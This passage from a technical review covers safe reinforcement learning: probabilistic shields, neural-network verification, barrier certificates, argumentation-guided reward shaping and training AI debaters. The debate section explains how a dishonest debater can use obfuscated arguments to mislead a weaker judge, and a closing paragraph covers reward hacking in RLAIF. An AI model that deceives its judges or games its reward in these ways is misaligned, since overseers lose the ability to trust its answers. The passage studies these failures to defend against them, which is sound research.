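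| reckless on the right only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless on both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

A shield without budgets has information only about the side the robot reached. Budgets supply the missing information by limiting in advance what the agent may do on the side it does not reach, so both theorems hold.

Before engineers can attach the robust shield to a finished policy that proposes only actions, someone has to calculate suitable budgets for it. This requires knowing how the policy behaves on both branches.

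Uncertainty about the probabilities makes the rule stricter. Suppose 1,000 samples show only that the chance of going left is between 0.45 and 0.55. Budgets of 1 and 0 then have a worst-case average of 0.55, which exceeds the threshold. The agent can declare a budget of at most 0.91 for the left, and its probability of being reckless there has the same limit. With 100,000 samples, the limit rises to 0.99, which is why reward recovers as the data grow.

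The optimality proof also requires the lowest achievable risk to be strictly below the threshold. If the shield uses a simplified model, each history in that model must correspond to only one history in the full environment. Soundness does not depend on this second condition.

### Collecting data under an imperfect shield

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a shield while the agent is still collecting data. Their method starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent learns under a provisional shield, which the method recomputes every 1,000 episodes from all the data so far.

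Early in training, a shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one that the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data needed to show that the harmless one is safe. The agent therefore picks a random action in 5% of steps, including actions that the shield would block. When no action meets the safety limit, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. Both exceptions help the agent learn, but they also allow violations during training.

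In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9%, similar to the 4.5% for a shield with the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward as it did with that shield, 8.3 compared with 19.9. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. That limit applies to the next 100 steps from the current state, not to the whole episode, and the default estimator gives no statistical guarantee.

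The length of the lookahead can greatly affect safety. In another task, the agent commits at the start to one of two roads, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road, and 40% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes.

### Learning a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies together, a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. Before each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's proposed action once and then following the backup policy. If the risk is below a limit for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts, and the rejected action receives a value of zero so that the task policy learns to stop proposing it.

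The risk limits for all steps add up to at most ε, the accepted risk for the whole run. According to the paper's safety theorem, the total risk is at most ε if the backup policy alone would stay within ε from the start. This condition is too weak to guarantee that bound. Suppose ε is 5%, divided equally over 100 steps, and the first step has an unavoidable 4% risk of a crash. The backup policy could avoid all risk after that, but the shield lets the task policy take a 0.04% risk at each of the other 99 steps, because the limit per step is 0.05%. The total risk is then 7.7%. The rule keeps the total within ε plus the backup policy's own risk from the start, so the stated bound holds when that policy has no risk.

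With this correction, the guarantee depends on how the shield obtains its risk estimates:

- In *exact* mode, it computes them from known transition probabilities. The guarantee applies from the first training step, but this mode does not solve the problem of unknown dynamics.
- In *model-based* mode, it estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience. The guarantee starts only after the agent has tried every action in every state a minimum number of times. That number grows with (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is the lookahead, ε′ the error allowance per step and |S| the number of states. For H = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and 100 states, this is ten billion, before a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.
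- In *model-free* mode, it learns the risks directly, without a model. The estimates converge to the right values in the limit, but there is no guarantee after any particular amount of training.

All three modes assume that danger shows up within a known, finite number of steps. In tests on small environments, RECREG met the safety threshold in almost all cases. The researchers measured this over the last 100 episodes of training, so the result excludes earlier violations.

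They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield. Safety here means the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
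| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every task, even though ProbShield has the stronger optimality theorem. The theorem shows that a good policy exists under the shield, but doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the gap to ProbShield's budgets, which give the agent many more choices to learn about. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, by no more than the reported spread.

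For larger problems, RECREG is combined with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a compressed model of its environment and trains on sequences of events simulated with that model. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy several times and averages the predicted violations. Any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model, which nobody has proved.

They tested this version on the Atari game *Seaquest* with two rules. The first requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The second requires it to surface only with a diver on board, avoid enemies and never run out of oxygen. RECREG earned more reward than the competing safe methods under both rules and had few violations. The second rule is a weak test because it largely describes good play, and DreamerV3 rarely broke it even without a safety method.

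### Proving safety once for a family of models

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees safety while the agent collects data. The method starts with equations for the dynamics that contain a few unknown quantities, rather than learning the dynamics from nothing. An expert proves that the shield is safe for every value of those quantities within given bounds. Measurements during operation then narrow the bounds, so the shield can allow more actions.

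In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The strongest braking command, B, always slows the train at a rate of at least b = θ_min B − φ_max, so from a speed v the train can stop within a distance of v²/2b.

Suppose the train is travelling at 40 metres per second and the initial bounds guarantee a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s². The shield has to reserve 1,600 metres for braking. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.85 m/s², 941 metres are enough, and the train can keep its speed for longer. The proof still applies because it covered every value within the original bounds.

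Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system starts with a total safety budget, such as a one-in-a-million chance of error, and each statistical update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing, but the shield keeps using the last ones.

The agent can learn which measurements to combine and when to spend the budget. It must make these choices before seeing the measured values, and it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Otherwise, it could keep only the readings that make the brakes look strong, and the statistical bound would no longer hold.

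Feng and colleagues prove that under these rules the whole run, including learning, is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget. The table compares their adaptive shield with one with fixed bounds. Neither allowed a crash in training or testing.

| Simulated task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
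| Train on one fixed hill, slope unknown | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

In the river task, the robot has to use a lamp to find a bridge. With fixed bounds, it never learned to cross, because the shield could not use what the lamp revealed. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank to the bridge. Shielding increased training time by at most 15%.

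An expert must know enough about the system to write the equations, choose initial bounds that contain the true values, and describe the measurement noise correctly. A computer can complete some of the proofs, but others need human help. The train also has to start far enough from its stopping point to stop in time under the initial, cautious bounds. θ and φ must stay constant during a run. If rain makes the rails slippery halfway through a journey, the brakes may become weaker than the lower bound allows, and the shield cannot correct for this because its updates can only tighten the bounds.

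## Proving properties of a trained policy

A shield has to run for as long as the agent does. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the trained policy is safe without a shield. This combines formal verification with reinforcement learning and, like shielding, does not use argumentation. The policy is usually a neural network, so the first task is to prove a property of the network's output for more inputs than anyone could test.

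### Bounding a network's output

A neural network verifier tries to prove that, for every input in a given region, a network produces an output that meets a given condition. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that scores three actions (forward, left and right) and takes the one with the highest score. The input region contains every sensor reading that could occur when an obstacle is directly ahead, given a known limit on sensor noise. The output condition is that "forward" never has the highest score.

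Most verifiers work by bound propagation, which computes limits on each neuron's output from limits on its inputs. Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed from one sensor reading x between −2 and 2. It has two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), speed = a − 2b

The speed must never exceed 1.2 metres per second. A verifier can try three methods, each more precise than the one before:

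1. **Intervals.** Neuron a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines a = 2 with b = 0, and no single x produces both.
2. **Linear bounds.** For every x in the region, a is at most (x + 2)/2 and b is at least (x − 1)/4. The speed is therefore at most (x + 2)/2 − (x − 1)/2 = 1.5. This is tighter because both bounds refer to the same x, but it is still above 1.2.
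3. **Branching.** The verifier splits the region at x = 0. In the left half both neurons output zero, so the speed is 0. In the right half a equals x, and b is at least (x − 1)/2, so the speed is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. Both halves are below 1.2, which proves the property.

Bounds of this kind are sound, meaning that any property they prove holds, but without branching they may fail to prove a true property. Branching can always settle whether a property holds for a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every neuron because each is either active or inactive. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, note that complete verification is NP-hard for this reason, so no known method is fast on every network.

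In practice, the tools do much better than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines linear bounds with branching and runs on a graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds without branching, proved 544. The lack of branching explains at most part of the gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks.

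Verifiers can have bugs. The competition's organizers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. A longer-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

When a property fails for some inputs, engineers need to know how many. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes methods that work backwards from the output condition to the inputs that satisfy it. These methods can give a proven lower bound on the share of inputs that are safe.

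### From one decision to the whole run

Proving a property of each single decision does not prove it for the closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot's network always outputs a brake command when an obstacle is less than one metre away. The robot can still crash if it needs two metres to stop. Marzari and colleagues also warn that small errors, harmless in a single step, can add up to a violation over a long run.

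The direct remedy is to unroll the loop, with one copy of the network for each time step. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) considers this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a verifier would have to analyse 50 or more connected copies. Propagating bounds from step to step takes less computation, but the errors compound. If each step overestimates the range of possible positions by 10%, the range after 50 steps is 117 times too wide.

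### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids unrolling. In discrete time, it is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions for some limit β:

1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is greater than β in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where V is at most β, the policy's action leads to a state where V is again at most β.

The run starts at or below β and no step can take it above β, so it never reaches an unsafe state. As with a shield's safe states, checking single steps is enough to show that runs of any length are safe.

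For example, suppose a robot drives along a corridor with walls one metre to either side of the centre line. It starts at most 0.5 metres from the centre line. In each step, its policy reduces that distance by 20%, and the uneven floor then moves the robot sideways by up to 0.1 metres. Let V be the distance from the centre line and β = 0.5. Whenever V is at most β, its next value is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot never touches a wall.

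To prove that the agent also reaches its goal, Mandal and colleagues replace the third condition with a stronger one. From every state outside the goal where V is at most β, V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε. V has a lower limit and can't fall forever, so the agent must eventually reach the goal. The proof can allow a long time for this, though. The spacecraft certificates use an ε of one ten-millionth, which allows ten million steps for V to fall by 1.

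### Certificates for random systems

If chance can always cause a failure, no function satisfies the third condition. The probabilistic version uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. To prove that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p, V must meet these conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/p in every unsafe state.
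4. From every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its present value.

With p = 0.01, V has to be at least 100 in unsafe states. Suppose the probability of reaching one were 0.02. If runs stopped on reaching an unsafe state, the expected value of V would eventually be at least 0.02 × 100 = 2. But V starts at 1 or less and its expected value never rises, so the probability can't be 0.02. The same argument rules out any probability above 0.01.

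The delivery robot's detour from the first section has a 0.2% chance of a collision and a 10% chance of a return to the start. Let V be 1 at the start, 0 at the goal and 100 at a collision. The expected value after one attempt is 0.002 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the risk of a collision is at most 1%. Raising the collision value to 450 makes the expected value exactly 1 and proves that the risk is at most 1/450 (about 0.22%), which is the exact risk. The shortcut, with its 5% chance of a collision, fails the test at p = 0.01 because collisions alone contribute 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the expected value, which is above 1.

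### Learning a certificate

For a robot with a neural policy, finding V by hand is rarely possible, so researchers usually train a second neural network to serve as V. Training uses a finite sample of states, and the conditions must hold in all of them. Mandal and colleagues close this gap with a loop:

1. Train a first controller with reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together until no sampled state violates the conditions.
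3. Have a verifier search the whole state region for a violation.
4. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 2. Otherwise, the certificate is proved.

In the docking task, the spacecraft has to approach its target without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Ordinary training did not reliably produce safe controllers. In 4,000 simulated runs, a network with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of runs. A network with two layers of 64 neurons kept to the limit in every run, and one with two layers of 200 did so in 92% of runs.

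For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. The loop had 12 hours for each attempt. With standard certificates, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, and only when the spacecraft started within one metre of the target along each axis. They then fixed the certificate's values by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, which left less to learn and check. This worked for starting distances of up to three metres.

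Chaining several certificates extends the range of starting distances. The first controller brings the spacecraft to the target from nearby. Each later controller starts from farther away and only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting distances of up to 11 metres and took about 5.7 hours.

Later work has made the verification step much faster. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate into one function that computes how much V changes in a step. α,β-CROWN bounds this function, splitting the state region into smaller boxes wherever the bound is inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

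*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar gain with a different method, which checks Lyapunov functions. These functions prove that a system settles at a target state. For a pendulum, each check took less than a second, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, ran for more than an hour without an answer in two of four trials.

Other researchers have changed the training. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) expands the training region in stages. Its controllers settle at the target from regions 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the loop by training on whole sets of states instead of single points. When the training error reaches zero, the certificate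 is valid and needs no separate check. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) produced certificates in three to five dimensions where an earlier method found none.

### Model checking the policy's Markov chain

If the states and actions are discrete and the transition probabilities are known, a model checker can compute a policy's risk without a certificate. Once the policy is fixed, each state has one action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) builds this chain from the initial state. It runs the network to get the action, adds every state that might follow, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then analyses the finished chain.

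The network's size hardly matters because COOL-MC only runs the network and never has to bound its output. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a policy that schedules repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The policy's network has four layers of 512 neurons. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, but the policy can reach only 27,856 of the states, with 227,468 transitions. In 51 seconds, the tool found a 3.55% chance that at least one bridge fails. The best possible policy has zero risk, so the learned one is not optimal. The deterioration rates are artificial, so these figures don't describe real bridges.

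The same method can show why a policy fails. When Gross altered the policy's input so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This is consistent with the policy having learned to neglect maintenance when the consequences fall after the simulation ends.

When a policy chooses among its actions at random, building the chain from only the most likely action gives just an estimate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the chain from the policy's action probabilities instead. Checking the whole MDP gives only upper and lower limits on the policy's risk, and runs out of memory sooner.

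COOL-MC cannot handle continuous states or policies with memory. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2022) instead uses abstract interpretation, which analyses whole sets of states together, for control tasks with uncertain sensors and actuators.

### Extracting a simpler policy

Engineers can also replace the network with a simpler policy that behaves similarly and verify the replacement. A decision tree is a natural choice. It selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether an obstacle is closer than two metres, so each path through the tests corresponds to a box of states in which the action is constant.

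This makes the tree much easier to check than a network. If a tree has 1,000 paths, a program can check its 1,000 boxes one by one. A network with 40 ReLU neurons, like the docking controller, can have up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Engineers still need a model of the environment to verify the closed loop, but they only have to analyse one fixed action within each box.

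The tree learns by imitating the network. If it trains only on states that the network visits, its first mistake may take it to an unfamiliar state, where it makes more mistakes. A common remedy is to run the tree, record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and train again with the added data. Training can also give more weight to states where the Q-values of the actions differ widely, because a wrong choice there loses more expected reward.

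The proof covers the tree, not the network, so the tree has to control the robot even if it earns less reward. The drop in reward may be small if the network uses less detail than it receives. In Gross's bridge study, reducing the first bridge's ten-point condition rating to three levels left the failure probability at about 3.5%.

### How far the proofs reach

The table compares the sizes of some of these problems. For the competition, the times are average limits per problem, not measured run times.

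| Source | Property | Network | States or inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | spacecraft docks safely | 40 neurons in the controller, 60 in the certificate | 4 continuous variables | 5.7 hours, with training |
| Ladner and colleagues | control system stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 continuous variables | limit of about 90 seconds |
| Gross | probability that a bridge fails | 2,048 neurons | 27,856 discrete states | 51 seconds |
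| Ladner and colleagues | image label survives small changes | 138 million parameters | 150,528 pixels | limit of 20 minutes |

The image classifier is at least 30,000 times larger than the control networks, but the verifier only has to examine small changes to one image, in some problems to a single pixel. A certificate, by contrast, has to hold throughout the state region. If a verifier had to cut each variable's range into ten parts, six variables would give a million boxes and twelve would give a trillion. Linear bounds often allow larger boxes, but the number of boxes still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

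Certificates also require equations for the environment. Delgrange notes that current methods need dynamics that are fully known and differentiable, or do not scale to large domains. A warehouse robot that steers by camera has no short list of state variables and no equation that predicts its next image.

Even a correct proof may not hold for the running program, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues report that an input very close to the boundary of a property may or may not count as a violation, depending on how the computer evaluates the network. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the one they need.

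## Arguments that guide training

A shield needs a list of possible outcomes, and a certificate needs equations for the environment. When engineers have neither, people may still have rules of thumb, preferences between two examples of behaviour, or the ability to follow a dispute about an answer. Argumentation can turn this knowledge into a reward for the agent to learn from. The resulting methods combine argumentation with reinforcement learning, without formal verification. Some come with theorems about the optimal policy or the equilibrium of a game, but none proves that the trained agent behaves safely.

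### Expert rules as arguments for actions

*Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Gao and Toni, 2014) describes a way to advise a team of agents that learn separately but share a goal. An expert writes rules that each recommend an action under some condition. In each state, every rule whose condition holds becomes an argument for its action.

They tested the method on Takeaway, a simulated soccer game. Takers learn to win the ball from keepers, who follow a fixed strategy and outnumber the takers by one. A taker can tackle the keeper with the ball or mark another keeper, which blocks the pass to that keeper. The expert supplied five kinds of rule, each serving a value:

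| Recommended action | Condition | Value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| tackle | this taker is closest to the ball holder | end the keepers' possession | 1 |
| mark a keeper | this taker has the smallest angle to that keeper, seen from the ball holder | intercept passes quickly | 2 |
| mark a keeper | this taker is closest to that keeper | tackle quickly after a pass | 2 |
| mark a keeper | no taker is near the line of the pass | prevent passes to open keepers | 3 |
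| mark a keeper | that keeper is far from every taker | prevent passes to distant keepers | 4 |

Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same taker, or the same action to different takers. Every attack is mutual, so the attacks alone often leave the grounded extension empty, as with the two Singapore driving rules. The ranking of values can break the tie, because an attack fails if its target serves a higher-ranked value than the attacking argument does.

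Suppose taker 1 has arguments for tackling, for marking keeper 2 and for marking keeper 3, while taker 2 has only an argument for marking keeper 3. Tackling serves the highest value, so the argument for it defeats taker 1's other two. Taker 1's argument for marking keeper 3 was the only one attacking taker 2's argument. The grounded extension therefore contains the arguments for taker 1 to tackle and for taker 2 to mark keeper 3.

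Gao and Toni prove that each taker gets at most one recommended action and that no two takers get the same one. If the grounded extension is empty, the takers learn without advice. The method also avoids searching through all combinations of actions. With ten takers and eleven actions per taker, there are about 26 billion joint actions, but the expert's rules produce only 410 possible arguments.

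### Turning advice into reward

The advice reaches the learner through reward shaping, which adds an extra term F to the reward. A careless choice of F can change what the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer player that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. One form of F avoids this:

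F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state. Suppose Φ is 1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching the ball earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Letting go earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 after one step of discounting, so the player gains nothing from the cycle.

The same cancellation happens along any run. After T steps the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero at the end, the return of every policy from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the basic result in 1999. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the conditions for it and its extensions:

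| Shaping term | Does the optimal policy stay the same? |
|---|---|
| any bonus | not in general |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | yes, if Φ is zero in every terminal state |
| γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where Φ changes during training | yes, if each term also uses the version in force when the agent was in that state |
| γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where Φ depends on the action | only if the agent corrects for Φ when it chooses actions |

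The correction in the last row matters because this term lowers the learned Q-value of an action by its potential. If two actions are worth 10 and 9 and have potentials of 2 and 0, their learned values are 8 and 9. An agent that doesn't add the potentials back will pick the worse action, against the advice.

Mistakes in this area are easy to make. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how researchers published a method for converting any bonus into an action-based potential, and others showed seven years later that the conversion can change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a simpler remedy, which is to reduce the weight of the bonus to zero during training.

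Gao and Toni use a different action-based form, called look-back advice:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ

The potential Φ is 2 for a recommended action and 0 for any other. The agent gets a bonus for following advice and loses it one step later. The 1999 theorem does not cover potentials that depend on the action, and Gao and Toni cite only experimental evidence that learning converges whatever the potentials are. The agent also keeps the bonus for the last action of an episode, because no later step subtracts it. In Takeaway, each step gives a reward of −1 and ending the episode gives 10. Ignoring discounting, a taker that ends the episode now with an unrecommended action earns 10. If it instead waits one step and finishes with a recommended action, it earns −1 + 10 + 2 = 11, although the slower finish is worse in the original game. Subtracting the last potential when the episode ends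 would remove the leftover bonus.

In the experiments with two and three takers, each repeated 30 times, advised takers won the ball sooner than unadvised ones throughout training. They also did better than a fixed strategy based on the same rules, so they could apparently correct errors in the advice. Earlier hand-made advice, such as keeping away from teammates, had helped three takers but misled two. A doctoral thesis on the method, *Argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning* (2014), reports faster learning in several other domains. These are small simulations from more than a decade ago. Rago and colleagues point out that such gains depend on an expert supplying the rules, and they question whether newer machine learning still has the problems the rules were meant to solve.

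A shaping term can satisfy every condition and still leave the agent unsafe. The delivery robot in the first section earns slightly more with a fast policy that sometimes hits people than with a slow one that never does. If shaping with a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the fast policy remains optimal, even if every expert argument supports driving slowly. The slow policy becomes optimal only if someone changes the original reward or forbids the fast policy.

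Arguments can also be part of the agent itself. Rago and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Riveret and colleagues in which each argument has a probability of being accepted, and rewards change these probabilities. The agent can use its arguments to deliberate about policies and to explain or predict its actions. Experiments with this system used a simple hand-made MDP. In a 2023 system by Otero and colleagues, an expert supplies the arguments and reinforcement learning finds the ranking that performs best. The ranked arguments then serve as the policy, so an explanation based on them describes exactly how the agent chooses. The explanations do not limit what either agent may do.

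### Getting more from human preferences

People who cannot write rules for a task can often tell which of two examples of behaviour is better. A common method collects such comparisons and trains a neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The agent then learns from the rewards this model predicts. Comparisons take up people's time, so *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) uses argumentation to get more training data from each one.

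Their method treats each trajectory, a short recorded path through a maze, as an argument about how to behave. Two trajectories attack each other if they are more than a set distance apart at any step. The method finds the preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that defend themselves against outside attacks. Because all attacks are mutual, each preferred extension is a group of similar paths to which no other path can be added without creating a conflict.

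A person compares some of the paths, and the method ranks two groups by counting which one's paths won more comparisons. One path counts as better than another if it belongs to some group that ranks above every group containing the other path. The reward model R̂ is trained to match these extended preferences, with

P(path 1 preferred) = exp R̂(path 1) / (exp R̂(path 1) + exp R̂(path 2)).

If the model predicts total rewards of 3 and 2, for example, it gives the first path a 73% chance of being preferred.

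With 100 random paths of 20 steps each, the method turned 100 human comparisons into 4,115 preferences. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the preferences in a test set.

| Source of preferences | Standard method | With argumentation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human comparisons | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| 200 human comparisons | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| simulated preferences | 89.5% | 95.4% |

With 100 human comparisons, the standard reward model gave higher rewards for moving down near the start, and its agent only moved down. The agent with the extended preferences moved through the maze. With 200 comparisons, the advantage in accuracy disappeared, although the policy still improved.

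The result reversed when Ward and colleagues repeated the whole cycle, using each new agent's paths to collect more preferences. After 15 minutes, the agent without argumentation finished at a distance of 0.76 from the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent with argumentation finished at 0.97, the same as the agent that only moved down. Distance is a rough measure, since the right route through a maze may first lead away from the goal, but they also consider this a surprising decrease in performance.

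The method has no safety theorem, and its central assumption can fail where safety depends on small differences. For example, two delivery routes may stay within half a metre of each other while only one enters a forklift lane. If the method groups them together, a person's approval of the safe route can count in favour of the dangerous one.

### Training models to debate

Ward and colleagues extend human judgements to more cases, while later researchers use debate to try to make each judgement more accurate. In debate, two AI models argue about an answer, and a judge less capable than either picks the winner, which earns reward. Unlike Dung's frameworks, debate has no formal attack relation, and the judge reads the arguments in ordinary language.

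Researchers hope that judging a dispute is easier than solving the problem. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. Their dispute may narrow to a single question that a person can check without understanding the whole program, such as which version of a library the company runs.

A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing, and the difficulty this creates is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so exactly one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible.

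Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the honest opponent's task. One player, Alice, answers the question and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, Bob, only estimates probabilities:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice states whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
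3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Together they imply a new probability for the question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, Alice gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, human judgement of a small claim replaces Bob's new estimate.

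In the factoring example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor and state that exactly one range does. Alice can't tell which range it is either, so she has no reliable way to find a large error in Bob's estimates.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can earn a positive expected payoff against any Bob, and that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's payoff. The first result assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim gives an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion.

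If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that a majority do is 4-stable, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is only 100-stable. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no two errors occur together, the conclusion is always wrong. Bob can defeat even a correct chain by slightly lowering many probabilities. The protocol then rejects a true argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

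Their second theorem concerns equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. If each assumption fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium, up to a small tolerance. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, that means more than 95% correct answers, but each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the square of ρ^(d+1)/ε, which in this example is 25,600², or about 655 million, before other factors. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, which must therefore stay small.

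The first preprint's definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem still defines truth by human judgement of the final claims, and it describes equilibria without proving that a particular training run reaches one. It also covers answers to questions only on average over a given distribution, so if a debate decides whether robot programs are safe, every error could involve a dangerous program even when the error rate is below 5%.

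### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and solved about two thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, the trained model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the model criticised the solution, and then the judge voted eight times. The writer and the critic divided the reward according to the votes. Training improved the model in both roles.

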